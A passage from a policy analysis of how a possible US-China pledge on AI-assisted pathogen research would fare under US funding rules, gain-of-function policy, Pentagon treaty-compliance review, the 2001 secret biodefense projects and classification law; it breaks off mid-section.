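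Each budget line covers a stage of development rather than a technology, so none of them shows how much the program spends on AI. A separate AI line might not make that spending much easier to track. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists three Army lines for AI research, in basic research, applied research and advanced technology, totaling $68 million in fiscal 2026. The 2027 request includes no money for any of them. The Army is very unlikely to have given up AI research, so it has probably moved the work to lines with other names.

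Spending on computing is also hard to trace. The Army requested $215 million for 2027 for a program that supplies supercomputers to military researchers. The vaccine-forecast project could use those machines without the cost appearing in a biodefense budget. An official who wanted to stop AI forecasts would therefore have to ask about individual projects.

### Why Pentagon guidance misses some laboratory work

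The Pentagon controls only part of the money that the Energy Department's laboratories get for biology. The Energy Department pays for some research directly, from a budget that Congress passes in a separate bill from the Pentagon's. Other agencies pay for some through what the department calls Strategic Partnership Projects. If the Pentagon sponsors the vaccine-forecast project this way, it describes the work it wants and sends the money under an agreement between the two departments. It can refuse to pay for a forecast or put limits in the description, but the scientists still work under the laboratory's contract with the Energy Department.

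Laboratory directors can also spend a small share of their budget, typically no more than about 6 percent, on research they propose themselves, called Laboratory Directed Research and Development. They fund it through a charge on the laboratory's other projects, including those the Pentagon sponsors, and Energy Department officials approve how they spend the money. If the Pentagon dropped the vaccine forecast, a director could propose to continue the modeling with these funds. The Pentagon's rules would not apply to that work, even though some of the money would have come from the Pentagon.

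A presidential order to every agency that funds biology would close that gap. Trump issued such an order in May 2025 for a different kind of research.

### The test case of Executive Order 14292

Gain-of-function research gives a germ or toxin new properties, and some of it makes the agent more dangerous. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 to stop the dangerous kind. The order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, weakening the effect of a vaccine or helping an agent spread. The definition covers work that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes and could have significant consequences for society, even if the work has a protective purpose.

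Trump told the White House science office to write guidance directing agencies to stop funding this research in China, other "countries of concern", and countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies were also to suspend this research in the United States until a new policy was ready, and any agency head who made an exception had to report it to the science office.

He also required new terms in every life-science contract and grant. Recipients must certify that they take no part in dangerous gain-of-function research abroad that breaks the rules. They must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who lied to get federal money. The government can hold a university responsible for what one of its scientists does, end its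 current funding, and bar it from life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties would worry a university much more than an Army laboratory, which the government would not sue.

In a notice titled *Implementation Update*, issued two days after the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting new applications for the banned work. A second NIH notice on June 18, also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), covered existing projects. According to the University of Maine, NIH would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the others, including collaborations that involved no money. Elliott (2025) reports that institutions had until June 30 to review their research.

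The White House issued the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the 120-day deadline in Trump's order ran out in early September 2025. For more than a year, scientists with suspended projects had no settled procedure for restarting them. Institutions had already spent time preparing for an earlier set of rules, which were due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

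The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing one of the seven outcomes with serious consequences. If research only has the potential to do so, an independent body must review it first. The policy applies to every federal agency that funds life sciences and expressly includes scientists at laboratories that contractors run for the government, so it also covers the Energy Department's laboratories.

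Institutions that take federal money must also check their privately funded research and report any that meets the definition. NIH has long attached similar conditions to its grants. Institutions it funds must follow its biosafety rules for genetic engineering, and in August NIH (2026) proposed extending those rules to naturally occurring pathogens. With a comparable clause on AI, the government could require a university to review its pathogen forecasts no matter who paid for them.

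Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to send guidance to institutions. They have until January 16, 2027, to put the new terms into awards. In July NIH told researchers that suspended projects would stay suspended until it had its own requirements ready (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). As of early December, no agency appears to have announced its guidance or the review body. A client newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), published on November 17, described the policy but mentioned neither. An agency might have written to its grantees privately, but projects suspended in mid-2025 are probably still suspended.

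Funders stopped the research within weeks, and a year and a half later they were apparently still working out how to decide what could resume. An AI clause would probably follow the same course if officials announced the ban before they had reviewers in place.

Funding conditions can also fail in court. In an unrelated dispute over diversity and vaccine hesitancy, a federal judge struck down NIH guidance that told staff to terminate certain grants. The Supreme Court left that part of his ruling in place, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers sue NIH alleging unconstitutional grant screening process*. OMB has proposed new rules for grants across the government, which would be an obvious place for a clause on AI. But AIBS (2026), an association of biologists, has joined 70 other organizations in asking Congress to block those rules because they see a risk of political interference in NIH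 grants.

### What a ban from Congress would add

Congress could make a funding limit harder to undo by writing it into law. A fiscal 2023 spending act already restricts funding for some pathogen research in countries of concern, and Trump cited it in his order. A later president could revoke the order in a day but would need Congress to repeal the law. Officials who knowingly spend money in violation of a congressional ban can also face discipline or prosecution, even if the contract has no clause about it.

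In July 2025 a House member introduced a bill to write Trump's order into law (LegiPlex, *US Federal House Bill HB4729*, 2025). A year later, White House officials acknowledged in a footnote to the new policy that they still needed legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function research at every American institution, including privately funded work.

A funding ban in the defense spending act would leave large gaps, because such bans typically apply only to money in the same act, and that act does not pay for the Energy Department's laboratories or the Homeland Security biodefense center. Congress would need to repeat the ban in two other bills or write a government-wide ban. Bans in spending acts also usually expire with the fiscal year, though Congress can renew them. The authorization act is a better place for a permanent rule, but a bad definition there would be difficult to fix. AI models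 change quickly, and Congress could take a year or more to correct a mistake that an agency could correct in a month.

### The vaccine-forecast project under two clauses

One possible clause would say, "No funds may be used to develop biological weapons with the aid of artificial intelligence." The vaccine-forecast project would pass because its purpose is protective, as it would under a pledge that restated the BWC, and its Pentagon sponsor could approve it the same day. The treaty-compliance lawyers who review defense projects would also ask much the same question, whether the project's purpose is protective.

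Another clause could ban a specific activity: "No funds may be used to predict, with artificial intelligence, how a pathogen could evade a vaccine, unless the head of the agency approves." The project fits this description exactly, so the laboratory would have to stop running the model while the sponsor asked for approval. The request would leave a record of who had allowed the work and why. The Army laboratory could continue to test existing vaccines, but it would have no forecast of how the pathogen could evade them.

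The July 2026 policy restricts research at a later stage. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use a model to design new forms of biological agents, unless a "country or entity of concern" is involved. The vaccine forecast could therefore go ahead. If Army scientists then wanted to make the predicted virus and test a vaccine against it, the policy would apply, and they would need a review or might have to give up the experiment. They might be able to use a harmless substitute instead.

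American officials thus could have stopped funding the kind of forecast that a research limit would restrict in July, but they decided against it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that they chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead. To carry out a research limit, Trump would have to reverse a decision his administration made less than five months ago. If the two governments wanted their scientists to study AI safeguards for biology together, the policy's exception for entities of concern might also prevent American agencies from funding work in China, even if it used only computers.

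### Whether a broad clause would stop useful research

Many biologists think that rules of this kind already do more harm than good. NTI, the non-profit that issued the February biosecurity statement with Chinese experts, supported some parts of Trump's order but warned that it "threatens crucial research" on protecting Americans from biological threats (*Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*). Infectious disease specialists argued in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the 2026 policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

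Scientists may avoid even permitted work because the penalties for misclassifying research are lopsided. Under the July policy, the lead scientist on each proposal must state in writing whether the research falls within the definition. Wrongly answering yes means extra paperwork and a review that should take about 90 days, while a scientist who wrongly answers no could lose federal funding for up to five years, as could her university. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers every year. A cautious scientist will answer yes or choose a different topic, probably with encouragement from her university's lawyers.

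The best-known example of this effect is in gun research. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress did not ban research on gun injuries, but the agency's officials feared losing more money and funded very little such research for over twenty years. Congress provided money for these studies in the 2020 budget. A clause against AI "weapons" work could have a similar effect if program managers thought any forecast about a dangerous pathogen might attract an angry letter from Congress.

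In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that could make the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH halted 21 projects but let ten resume before the pause ended in December 2017. The decision to let almost half resume suggests that the original rule was too broad. It also shows that exceptions can work when someone is available to grant them. These figures exclude projects that scientists never proposed, and there could be more of those.

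Scientists may also respond by rewording their proposals. The researchers who sued NIH in September 2026 claim that it screens grants for 235 keywords, and that scientists whose grants are flagged often have to remove the words or alter the project. The court has not ruled on these claims. If officials searched proposals for "pathogen" and "artificial intelligence", the vaccine-forecast team could describe its model as statistics and continue the same work.

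Defenders of funding limits reply that careful drafting can prevent most of the damage. The July policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, and it does not require scientists to flag outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the policy, especially its case-by-case review of uncertain projects, because no list can anticipate every risky experiment (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). He therefore wants reviewers to have more discretion, whereas scientists worried about losing their funding would usually prefer a list.

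Waivers would protect defense research best, but they could also make the pledge meaningless. Under the July policy, an agency head can request a review within 30 days for a project that is "critical to national security" and whose benefits exceed its risks. A Pentagon sponsor could make this claim about almost any threat assessment, including the vaccine forecast. If a research limit included such an exception, Chinese negotiators would surely ask for one too.

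## Legal and treaty-compliance review of American defense research

A funded biodefense project may still need approval from government lawyers or scientists. Three separate reviews could apply, and a project that passes one can fail another because their criteria differ.

| Review | When it applies | Who decides | Question | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review (Pentagon law of war directive, July 2020) | The military plans to buy or modify a weapon | Lawyers for the military service concerned | Does a treaty or the law of war forbid the weapon? | Approval, approval with limits on use, or rejection |
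| Arms control compliance review (Pentagon Directive 2060.01, June 2020) | A planned activity raises doubts under an arms control agreement | An under secretary of defense, advised by a review group | Is the activity consistent with American obligations? | Certification, a revised plan, or no certification |
| Life-science safety review (government-wide policy, July 2026) | Research could produce one of seven dangerous outcomes | The funding agency and an independent review body | How likely and how serious is that outcome? | Funding, funding after review, or no funding |

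The weapons review matters least for a pledge. Its lawyers ask whether a weapon is banned by treaty, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers could aim it at military targets alone. A biological weapon would fail at once, but nobody would submit the vaccine-forecast project for this review, because a forecast is not a weapon. The safety review would not cover the project either until someone wanted to make the predicted virus, because the July policy excludes most work done only on computers. Until then, only the arms control review could apply.

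### How the Pentagon checks projects against treaties

The Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020), usually called Directive 2060.01, sets the rules for this review. It appears to be the current version, and the Department of the Air Force's *International Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Treaties and Agreements* (2024) shows that the services were still applying it.

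The directive covers every Pentagon "component", meaning each military service, agency and command. If a component plans research, tests or anything else that "reasonably raises an issue" of compliance, its head must ask for clearance before the work starts. The head must also ask when in doubt. The request goes to the compliance review group for the relevant treaty. A treaty manager chairs the group, and the other members represent the Pentagon's policy office, its General Counsel and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group sends a recommendation, along with any dissenting views from components, to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who decides whether to certify the work.

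Much depends on whether the component thinks there is an issue to raise. At a February 2008 meeting, officials explained how they handled this for the BWC, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009). Every year the treaty manager asked the components to list their biological projects and explain why each one complied. The list had to include threat assessment, modeling and simulation, so it would have included the vaccine forecast. But the components certified their own compliance without common criteria, and a project could start unless someone stopped it. The review group met only when a member or a component asked, and the treaty manager usually tried to settle a problem informally first.

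### Homeland Security and the Energy Department

The Department of Homeland Security had a much stricter system by 2008, partly because its biodefense center at Fort Detrick had worried people from the beginning. In a 2004 presentation, the center's deputy director listed genetic engineering and new ways of delivering a threat among the center's planned subjects. Enemark observed in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that an offensive program would have described its work in the same language.

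Under a 2005 directive, a compliance office examined every relevant research project, about 150 a year, including studies that existed only on paper. The laboratory filled in a checklist and a summary that covered the purpose of the work, the germs and equipment involved, and any intelligence behind it. The office then sorted the projects by how much concern they might cause:

- Category 1 projects raised no concern, and senior officials normally just read a summary.
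- Category 2 projects might look suspicious to an outsider, for example because they would produce data on critical vulnerabilities. A compliance officer briefed the senior officials on each one.
- Category 3 projects involved experiments that a federal advisory board had listed as easy to misuse, or germs, equipment or procedures that could raise questions about intent. The lead scientist or program manager also had to brief the officials, and every member of the group had to sign the decision.

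Work generally could not begin until the group had approved it, and a significant change to a project required a new review. By February 2008, no dispute had gone to the secretary for a decision, perhaps because the office settled problems early or because its members seldom objected. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published these details seventeen years ago, and the department may have changed the system since.

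Public documents show less clearly how the Energy Department checks its own biological research against the treaty. Its laboratories do some work for other departments, which apply their own reviews to it. The Pentagon asked for reports on anything it funded, and Homeland Security collected its checklist from national laboratories as well as universities. But neither review would cover modeling that had no outside sponsor.

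An assessment of a November 2000 meeting between British and American military officers on non-lethal weapons claimed that the BWC and other treaties did not apply to the Justice and Energy departments. It recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with those departments to develop technologies it could not pursue itself. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, rightly calls this reading "ludicrous", since the BWC binds the whole country. A pledge would be easier to confine to one department because it would not legally bind the whole country.

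### What reviewers would do with a pledge

Directive 2060.01 requires Pentagon activities to be "fully consistent with U.S. obligations" under arms control agreements. The pledge would not be one of those obligations. Unless the directive changed, a Pentagon lawyer reviewing the vaccine forecast would therefore still compare it with the BWC and approve it, even if Trump and Xi had agreed to a research limit.

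The 2001 version of the directive called for activities to be "fully compliant with arms control agreements", and a lawyer could perhaps have argued that a joint statement was an agreement. The 2020 wording makes that argument harder, although the directive never defines an arms control agreement. The Pentagon's leaders could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that names the pledge. The under secretary, who can issue guidance under the directive, could also tell components to follow the pledge, but a component that disagreed could argue that the guidance exceeded the directive.

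A pledge that restated the BWC might also affect the review through the General Counsel, who interprets arms control agreements for the Pentagon. If the restatement expressly covered design work done on computers, the General Counsel could adopt that reading, and reviewers would then apply it as part of the treaty.

In 2008, Homeland Security's reviewers had more freedom than the Pentagon's. After checking that a project was legal, they considered presidential decisions, White House guidance, how the work would look to others, and whether it was worth the risk. They could probably have counted a pledge against a project from the day the president made it. The two departments might therefore judge the same forecast differently, which would give a sponsor a reason to take it to the Pentagon.

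Written guidance from the White House can stop constraining research if reviewers do not use it. In December 1975, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, sent a memorandum on what the BWC allowed. Tucker notes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the memorandum authorized studies of American vulnerability but did not mention creating new pathogens or ways to weaponize them. He thinks secret projects in the late 1990s clearly went beyond it. A government lawyer could reply that Scowcroft's list of permitted work began with the word "including" and so left room for other protective research. Lawyers could make the same argument about a pledge written as a list of examples.

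### The three projects disclosed in 2001

In September 2001, the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret biodefense projects. All three copied something an enemy might do, and officials disagreed about whether the treaty allowed this.

In Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA had a contractor build and test a model of a small Soviet germ bomb. The agency had tried to obtain a real one because another country reportedly wanted to buy it. The model had no fuse, and the testers used harmless substitutes for germs. CIA lawyers approved the project because its intent was defensive. The White House found out after the work had started, and one of its lawyers led a review by several departments, which also found no violation. Officials debated the question again after the tests and could not agree. A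 State Department official argued that the treaty banned building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason.

In Project Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory made only harmless substitutes. Clinton administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the project to the White House. But a Pentagon spokeswoman said all the work had gone through legal review and interagency consultation, Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

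Jefferson, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, included a plan to reproduce a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal. The Pentagon wanted to know whether the modified anthrax could defeat the vaccine that American soldiers were receiving, and Russia had not supplied a sample. Pentagon lawyers said that the plan complied with the BWC. According to Leitenberg, the Army's medical institute had earlier decided against the experiment because it might violate the treaty. The Pentagon gave final approval in October 2001.

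#### Whether the projects were lawful

Jefferson is the easiest of the projects to defend as lawful because it had a protective purpose and called for a gram or less of the germ. Scientists already knew of the Russian strain, and millions of soldiers depended on the vaccine. Enemark, who is critical of American biodefense, thinks this is probably the fairer reading. Supporters of Bacchus could likewise argue that small amounts of harmless bacteria threatened nobody, and that the government learned how easily someone else could build such a factory.

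Clear Vision is harder to defend because Article I treats germs and weapons differently. The clause on germs has an exception for protective purposes, while the clause on weapons bans equipment "designed" to use germs for hostile purposes. Enemark argues that "designed" refers to the object, not to what its owner intends to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, a government cannot build a germ bomb even to learn how to defend against it. The same argument could apply to the Bacchus factory as equipment, though less convincingly, since a factory makes germs and does not deliver them.

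American criminal law is looser than the BWC. As Enemark describes it, the 1990 statute that implements the treaty exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes. This exemption may be why government lawyers were comfortable with Clear Vision, but a country cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty.

James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, seems to have supported both sides. Enemark cites him for the view that the drafters never meant to allow delivery devices for defense. But when Miller and colleagues described the projects to him in 2001, he called the research "foolish, but not illegal", and said experiments on germs or munitions could be justified if scientists did them openly. Perhaps he thought a model without a fuse was too incomplete to count as a weapon. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control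 agency, told the New York Times that the administration's reading was a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty.

Several officials also admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three projects. In 2005, for example, the State Department accused China of keeping part of an offensive program, citing published studies by Chinese military scientists on subjects such as how long bacteria survive in the air. The center at Fort Detrick was planning research on similar subjects at the time. The overlap suggests that approval by one country's lawyers would not persuade anyone in the other, though it does not show that the Chinese work was innocent.

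#### Why the projects were missing from American declarations

BWC members have agreed to send each other yearly declarations about their biodefense programs, and the United States had presented its own as a model. The US declarations mentioned none of the three projects. Leitenberg found that the United States declared only Pentagon programs, and not all of those. He thinks it relied on the wording of the form, which asks about facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefense. A laboratory could go undeclared if secret biodefense work was only a small part of what it did.

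Tucker thought the administration was implying that the declarations did not cover the CIA. That might explain Clear Vision's omission, but the Pentagon ran Bacchus and Jefferson. A wish for secrecy explains all three omissions. Officials told Miller and colleagues that this wish was also a significant reason President Bush had rejected the draft inspection agreement that summer. The Pentagon's spokeswoman denied this.

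The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued in an editorial that the silence was itself harmful. Declaring where a country's biodefense work takes place usually reassures other governments. If they learn the same facts from a leak, any of their officials who want a weapons program gain an argument for one.

### Whether designing a germ on a computer counts as developing one

Suppose a military team uses an AI model to design a more dangerous virus, saves the design, but never makes the virus. Article I does not define "develop", so lawyers could read the word in at least two ways.

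On the narrow reading, the team has only done research. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty that would also have banned "research aimed at production" of biological weapons, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out. The article bans developing agents and toxins, which are physical things, and a computer file cannot infect anybody. Enemark sees no breach of international law in a Los Alamos National Laboratory simulation of a smallpox attack on a city. But that simulation modeled an existing germ, so it is only a partial guide to a model that proposes a new one.

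On the broad reading, the design already counts as development, just as engineers are developing an aircraft long before the first one flies. The treaty also lists "develop" separately from "produce", so developing must include something that happens before production. Its preamble says that members want to "exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using germs as weapons, and letting an army keep a library of finished designs would fit poorly with that aim. The treaty does not mention research, but this does not settle the matter because, as Leitenberg notes, governments have never agreed where research ends and development begins.

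David Huxsoll, who had commanded the Army's medical institute at Fort Detrick, told the Senate in 1989 that basic research for a vaccine and for a weapon looks much the same, but that the work then diverges. He drew the line between permitted and prohibited work fairly early, putting efforts to make a germ more virulent on the prohibited side. He was talking about laboratory work, though, and computer design did not yet raise the question of where to draw that line.

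The broad reading seems better for a detailed design made for an attack. Otherwise a government could do most of the intellectual work on a weapon without violating the treaty until it ordered the DNA. The narrow reading is more plausible for a general forecast, which may indicate that a vaccine is likely to become less effective but give no instructions for making anything.

The vaccine-forecast project is lawful under the BWC on either reading, because its purpose is protective. The choice of definition matters for a team with a hostile purpose. It also matters for anyone who uses AI to design a device for spreading germs, because on Enemark's reading the clause on weapons has no exception for defense.

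The United States and China could settle the definition between themselves with a sentence in the pledge. That sentence would not bind the treaty's more than 180 other members, because all parties normally have to agree on what a treaty means. American prosecutors would often not need the sentence, because the criminal statute also covers attempts and conspiracies to develop a biological weapon.

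### What a test for AI work could say

If the White House wanted reviewers to enforce a research limit, it would have to give them questions that they could answer. A directive might say:

"Before a project uses AI to predict or design a more harmful form of a pathogen, reviewers must find that the work serves a named protective purpose, that the purpose requires it, and that no less risky method would do. Building the result in a laboratory requires further approval."

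Requiring a named purpose should be the easiest part to accept, since participants at the 2008 meeting generally agreed that biodefense work should contribute specifically to protection. The sponsor of the vaccine forecast would have to say which vaccine it was for and who would use the results, and "understanding the threat" would not be enough as a purpose.

The participants disagreed strongly about necessity. One proposal would have required a project to be "critical", meaning that it would significantly improve a country's defenses. Opponents said that nobody could measure this and that the requirement would stop too much good work. They have a point, because scientists often cannot tell how useful a forecast will be until they have made it. Some participants thought the requirement made more sense for work close to weaponization, where a mistake would have worse consequences. Reviewers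 of AI projects could adopt the same compromise by asking for stronger reasons as a model's output gets closer to a usable design.

Asking whether safer methods exist might do more good than arguing about whether the research is necessary. A model could rank possible vaccines by how well they work as the virus changes, without listing the changes that defeat the weaker ones. Tucker suggests drugs and vaccines that work against many germs, and factories that can respond quickly to a new one. These would reduce the need for forecasts but would probably cost far more than a few months of computer time.

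The last sentence of the test would stop researchers from making a germ that has only been predicted. Homeland Security once had a similar policy. In 2004 Gerald Parker, an official there, said that the department would not make germs more harmful for "what-if" studies, but might have to examine a modified germ if validated information indicated that somebody had already made it. At the 2008 meeting, someone proposed a similar rule for all threat assessment. Others objected that civilian health agencies routinely create new pathogens for peaceful reasons, and asked whether evidence that an enemy wanted to make a germ would satisfy the rule.

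An AI forecast is almost by definition a "what-if" study. Under Parker's rule, scientists could run the model but could not build the virus it predicted, because nobody would have made that virus yet. This would be a serious drawback if the virus later emerged naturally. Tucker would make an exception only for a modified germ that another country had already developed, and only with the president's special authorization. That requirement is strict, but it would at least make clear who had approved the work.

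#### Who should apply the test

Tucker also argued that departments should not review their own biodefense projects, since their lawyers may face pressure to find a justification for approving them. The known facts about the 2001 projects support his argument. The CIA's lawyers approved Clear Vision, the Pentagon's lawyers approved the Jefferson plan, and the clearest objection to Clear Vision came from the State Department, which had no project of its own at stake. The Pentagon's review group would not have covered Clear Vision, because the CIA is not part of the Pentagon. In 2008 the intelligence agencies were still designing their own review system.

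Many participants at the 2008 meeting opposed a formal review by several departments. They said it would be slow and expensive, and that officials from different agencies already talked to each other and would notice a violation. The last claim is hard to believe after Bacchus. Other participants wanted outside review only for the few projects close to what the treaty prohibits, which seems more practical, provided the sponsor does not decide which projects those are.

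Canada has gone further. As of 2008, three experts from outside the government were briefed on every biological and chemical defense project in its defense department, including the secret ones, and published a yearly report on the projects that were not secret. Canada's program was less than a hundredth the size of the Pentagon's, so an American version would need more experts, and the agencies would have to trust them with secrets.

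### The vaccine forecast before and after a pledge

Today the Pentagon sponsor of the vaccine-forecast project would probably list it in a yearly report with a sentence about its protective purpose. The review group would discuss it only if someone thought it raised an issue. If Homeland Security sponsored the same forecast and still used its 2008 system, the project would fall into at least Category 2, because it would produce data on a critical vulnerability. It might well be Category 3, since the advisory board's list of worrying experiments included work that undermines a vaccine. The scientists would then have to justify the project to senior officials before starting it.

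Only a research limit written into Directive 2060.01 would change this at the Pentagon. Under that limit, the Army laboratory could not run the model until the review group had met. The sponsor could make a good case for the forecast's purpose but a weaker one for its necessity, because vaccine makers have often managed by waiting for a new variant and then responding to it. The group might approve the forecast on condition that the model's output be limited to which vaccines held up best. The laboratory could then test the best-performing vaccine against every existing variant, but it would need another approval to make the predicted variant that the vaccine was meant to stop.

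## Classification rules and programs hidden from review

The Pentagon's review group could apply a research limit to the vaccine forecast only if its members knew the forecast existed. Secrecy rules determine who may know about a sensitive project, and they also limit what either government could tell the other about its defensive work with AI.

### How biological research becomes secret

Most American secrecy rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The order appears to still be in force, as no replacement is publicly known. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* linked to it and said that nearly all classification is governed by executive order.

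Under the order, an official may classify information only if the government produced, owns or controls it and the official can describe how disclosure would damage national security. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. At least two could cover the vaccine forecast: scientific matters relating to national security, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The forecast describes how a vaccine fails, so it might also fall under a third category, which covers vulnerabilities of projects and systems that matter to national security. But officials are not supposed to classify basic research with no clear link to national security, or any information when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

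Only a few US officials are authorized to make an original decision to classify information. They record their decisions in classification guides, which list which facts are secret and at what level, and everyone else applies the guides to new documents. In 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million that followed from earlier ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The agencies' figures were unreliable, but the gap is too large for errors to explain. If a pledge is meant to change how the government handles AI forecasts, rewriting one guide would accomplish much more than arguing over individual documents.

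The order forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law" or to prevent embarrassment. These bans would protect a pledge less than they seem to, because breaking a non-binding pledge violates no law, so only the embarrassment ban would apply to an official who hid a breach. Both bans also depend on motive, and an official who wants to hide an awkward forecast can usually justify classifying it by saying, truthfully, that it describes a weakness in a vaccine. Anyone with authorized access to the information may challenge its classification and appeal to a panel from several agencies, but an outsider would have to learn that the information existed before asking about it.

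### Open research and nuclear secrets

University research, by contrast, is open by default. In September 1985 Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control over such work, the funding agency has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Otherwise the agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, except where a statute allows it.

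Universities welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, written soon afterwards, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. The Pentagon later told the military services and defense agencies to respect the policy in their research contracts (AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*). The directive is still in effect but under pressure, mainly because of worries about China, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*.

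A pledge could add to that pressure by accident. Suppose the Pentagon paid a university to run part of the vaccine forecast and, to honor the pledge, asked to approve the results before publication. Fundamental research is generally exempt from export controls, but researchers can lose the exemption if they accept national security restrictions on publishing. The university might then need a license before a foreign student could work with some of the technology, or it might drop the project.

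The July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research is already in tension with NSDD-189 because it appears to restrict unclassified research. The U.S. government expects scientists whose experiments need review to plan how they will manage sensitive information, and may make such steps a condition of funding.

Congress set separate secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret until officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how far the act applies to private work.

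| Information | Starting position | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Secret by statute | Officials who decide to release it |
| Biological research in a government program | Open until an official classifies it | An official with classification authority, or staff following a guide |
| Federally funded fundamental research | Open | The funding agency, by classifying it, preferably before the award |

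No comparable statute makes dangerous biology secret from the moment it is created. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes even laboratory safety as depending on a mixture of laws, guidance and self-governance. A "born secret" rule for AI forecasts would probably be a mistake, because thousands of civilian laboratories study how viruses change and vaccine makers need their results. By contrast, the government controlled nearly all nuclear weapons research when Congress wrote the first such rule in 1946.

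### Whether a pledge would open the work or close it

A pledge could lead officials to disclose more. If the United States wanted China to believe that its AI forecasts were defensive, it could publish a list of them with the purpose, sponsor and laboratory for each. The order on classification allows this, since it directs officials to put secret material in a separate annex when only a small part of a document is secret. The vaccine-forecast project could have an open summary and a secret annex with the predicted changes.

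The same pledge could just as easily make officials more secretive. A forecast that nobody noticed before the summit would afterwards look like a breach of the president's promise. A program manager might reasonably worry about bad press, and she would also have a legitimate security concern, because publishing a list of the ways a vaccine fails could help an attacker. She could keep the work secret without deciding which reason mattered more to her.

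Officials seem more likely to choose secrecy than disclosure unless the president orders otherwise. Releasing something harmful could end their careers, but they are rarely punished for classifying too much. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to fine senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and to reward employees who successfully challenge bad classification decisions. Neither measure would help much with a vaccine forecast, because there are good reasons to keep part of it secret.

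The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, cites the ban on biological weapons as a case where "cooperative mutual restraint" denies rivals an advantage and saves American money. It also promises to roll back overclassification, but its stated reason is to let more experts work on national security, not to reassure China. It also calls for stronger protection of American research against foreign theft.

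A president who wanted disclosure could get it quickly. In July 2026 Trump said that Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, and former officials feared for intelligence sources and foreign relationships (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). An order to publish a list of AI biodefense projects would be far narrower, but someone would still have to review each project first, because even a title can reveal which vaccine the military doubts.

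Publishing a list also commits a government to making it complete. In 2001, a newspaper reported three projects missing from American declarations. If the United States declared twelve projects under the pledge and a newspaper then found a thirteenth, Chinese officials would have better grounds for suspicion than if it had declared none.

The two governments could instead exchange lists privately. The president can direct agencies to share classified information with a foreign government, so nothing would have to become public. Anything China sent in confidence would count as "foreign government information", and American officials must presume that leaking it would harm national security. The exchange might reassure the few officials who saw the lists, but it would exclude outside scientists, who would be best placed to notice that a description made no sense.

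### What guidance on AI results would have to decide

Classification guides for biology deal mostly with facts that people discover in experiments. A guide for AI results would have to settle several awkward questions:

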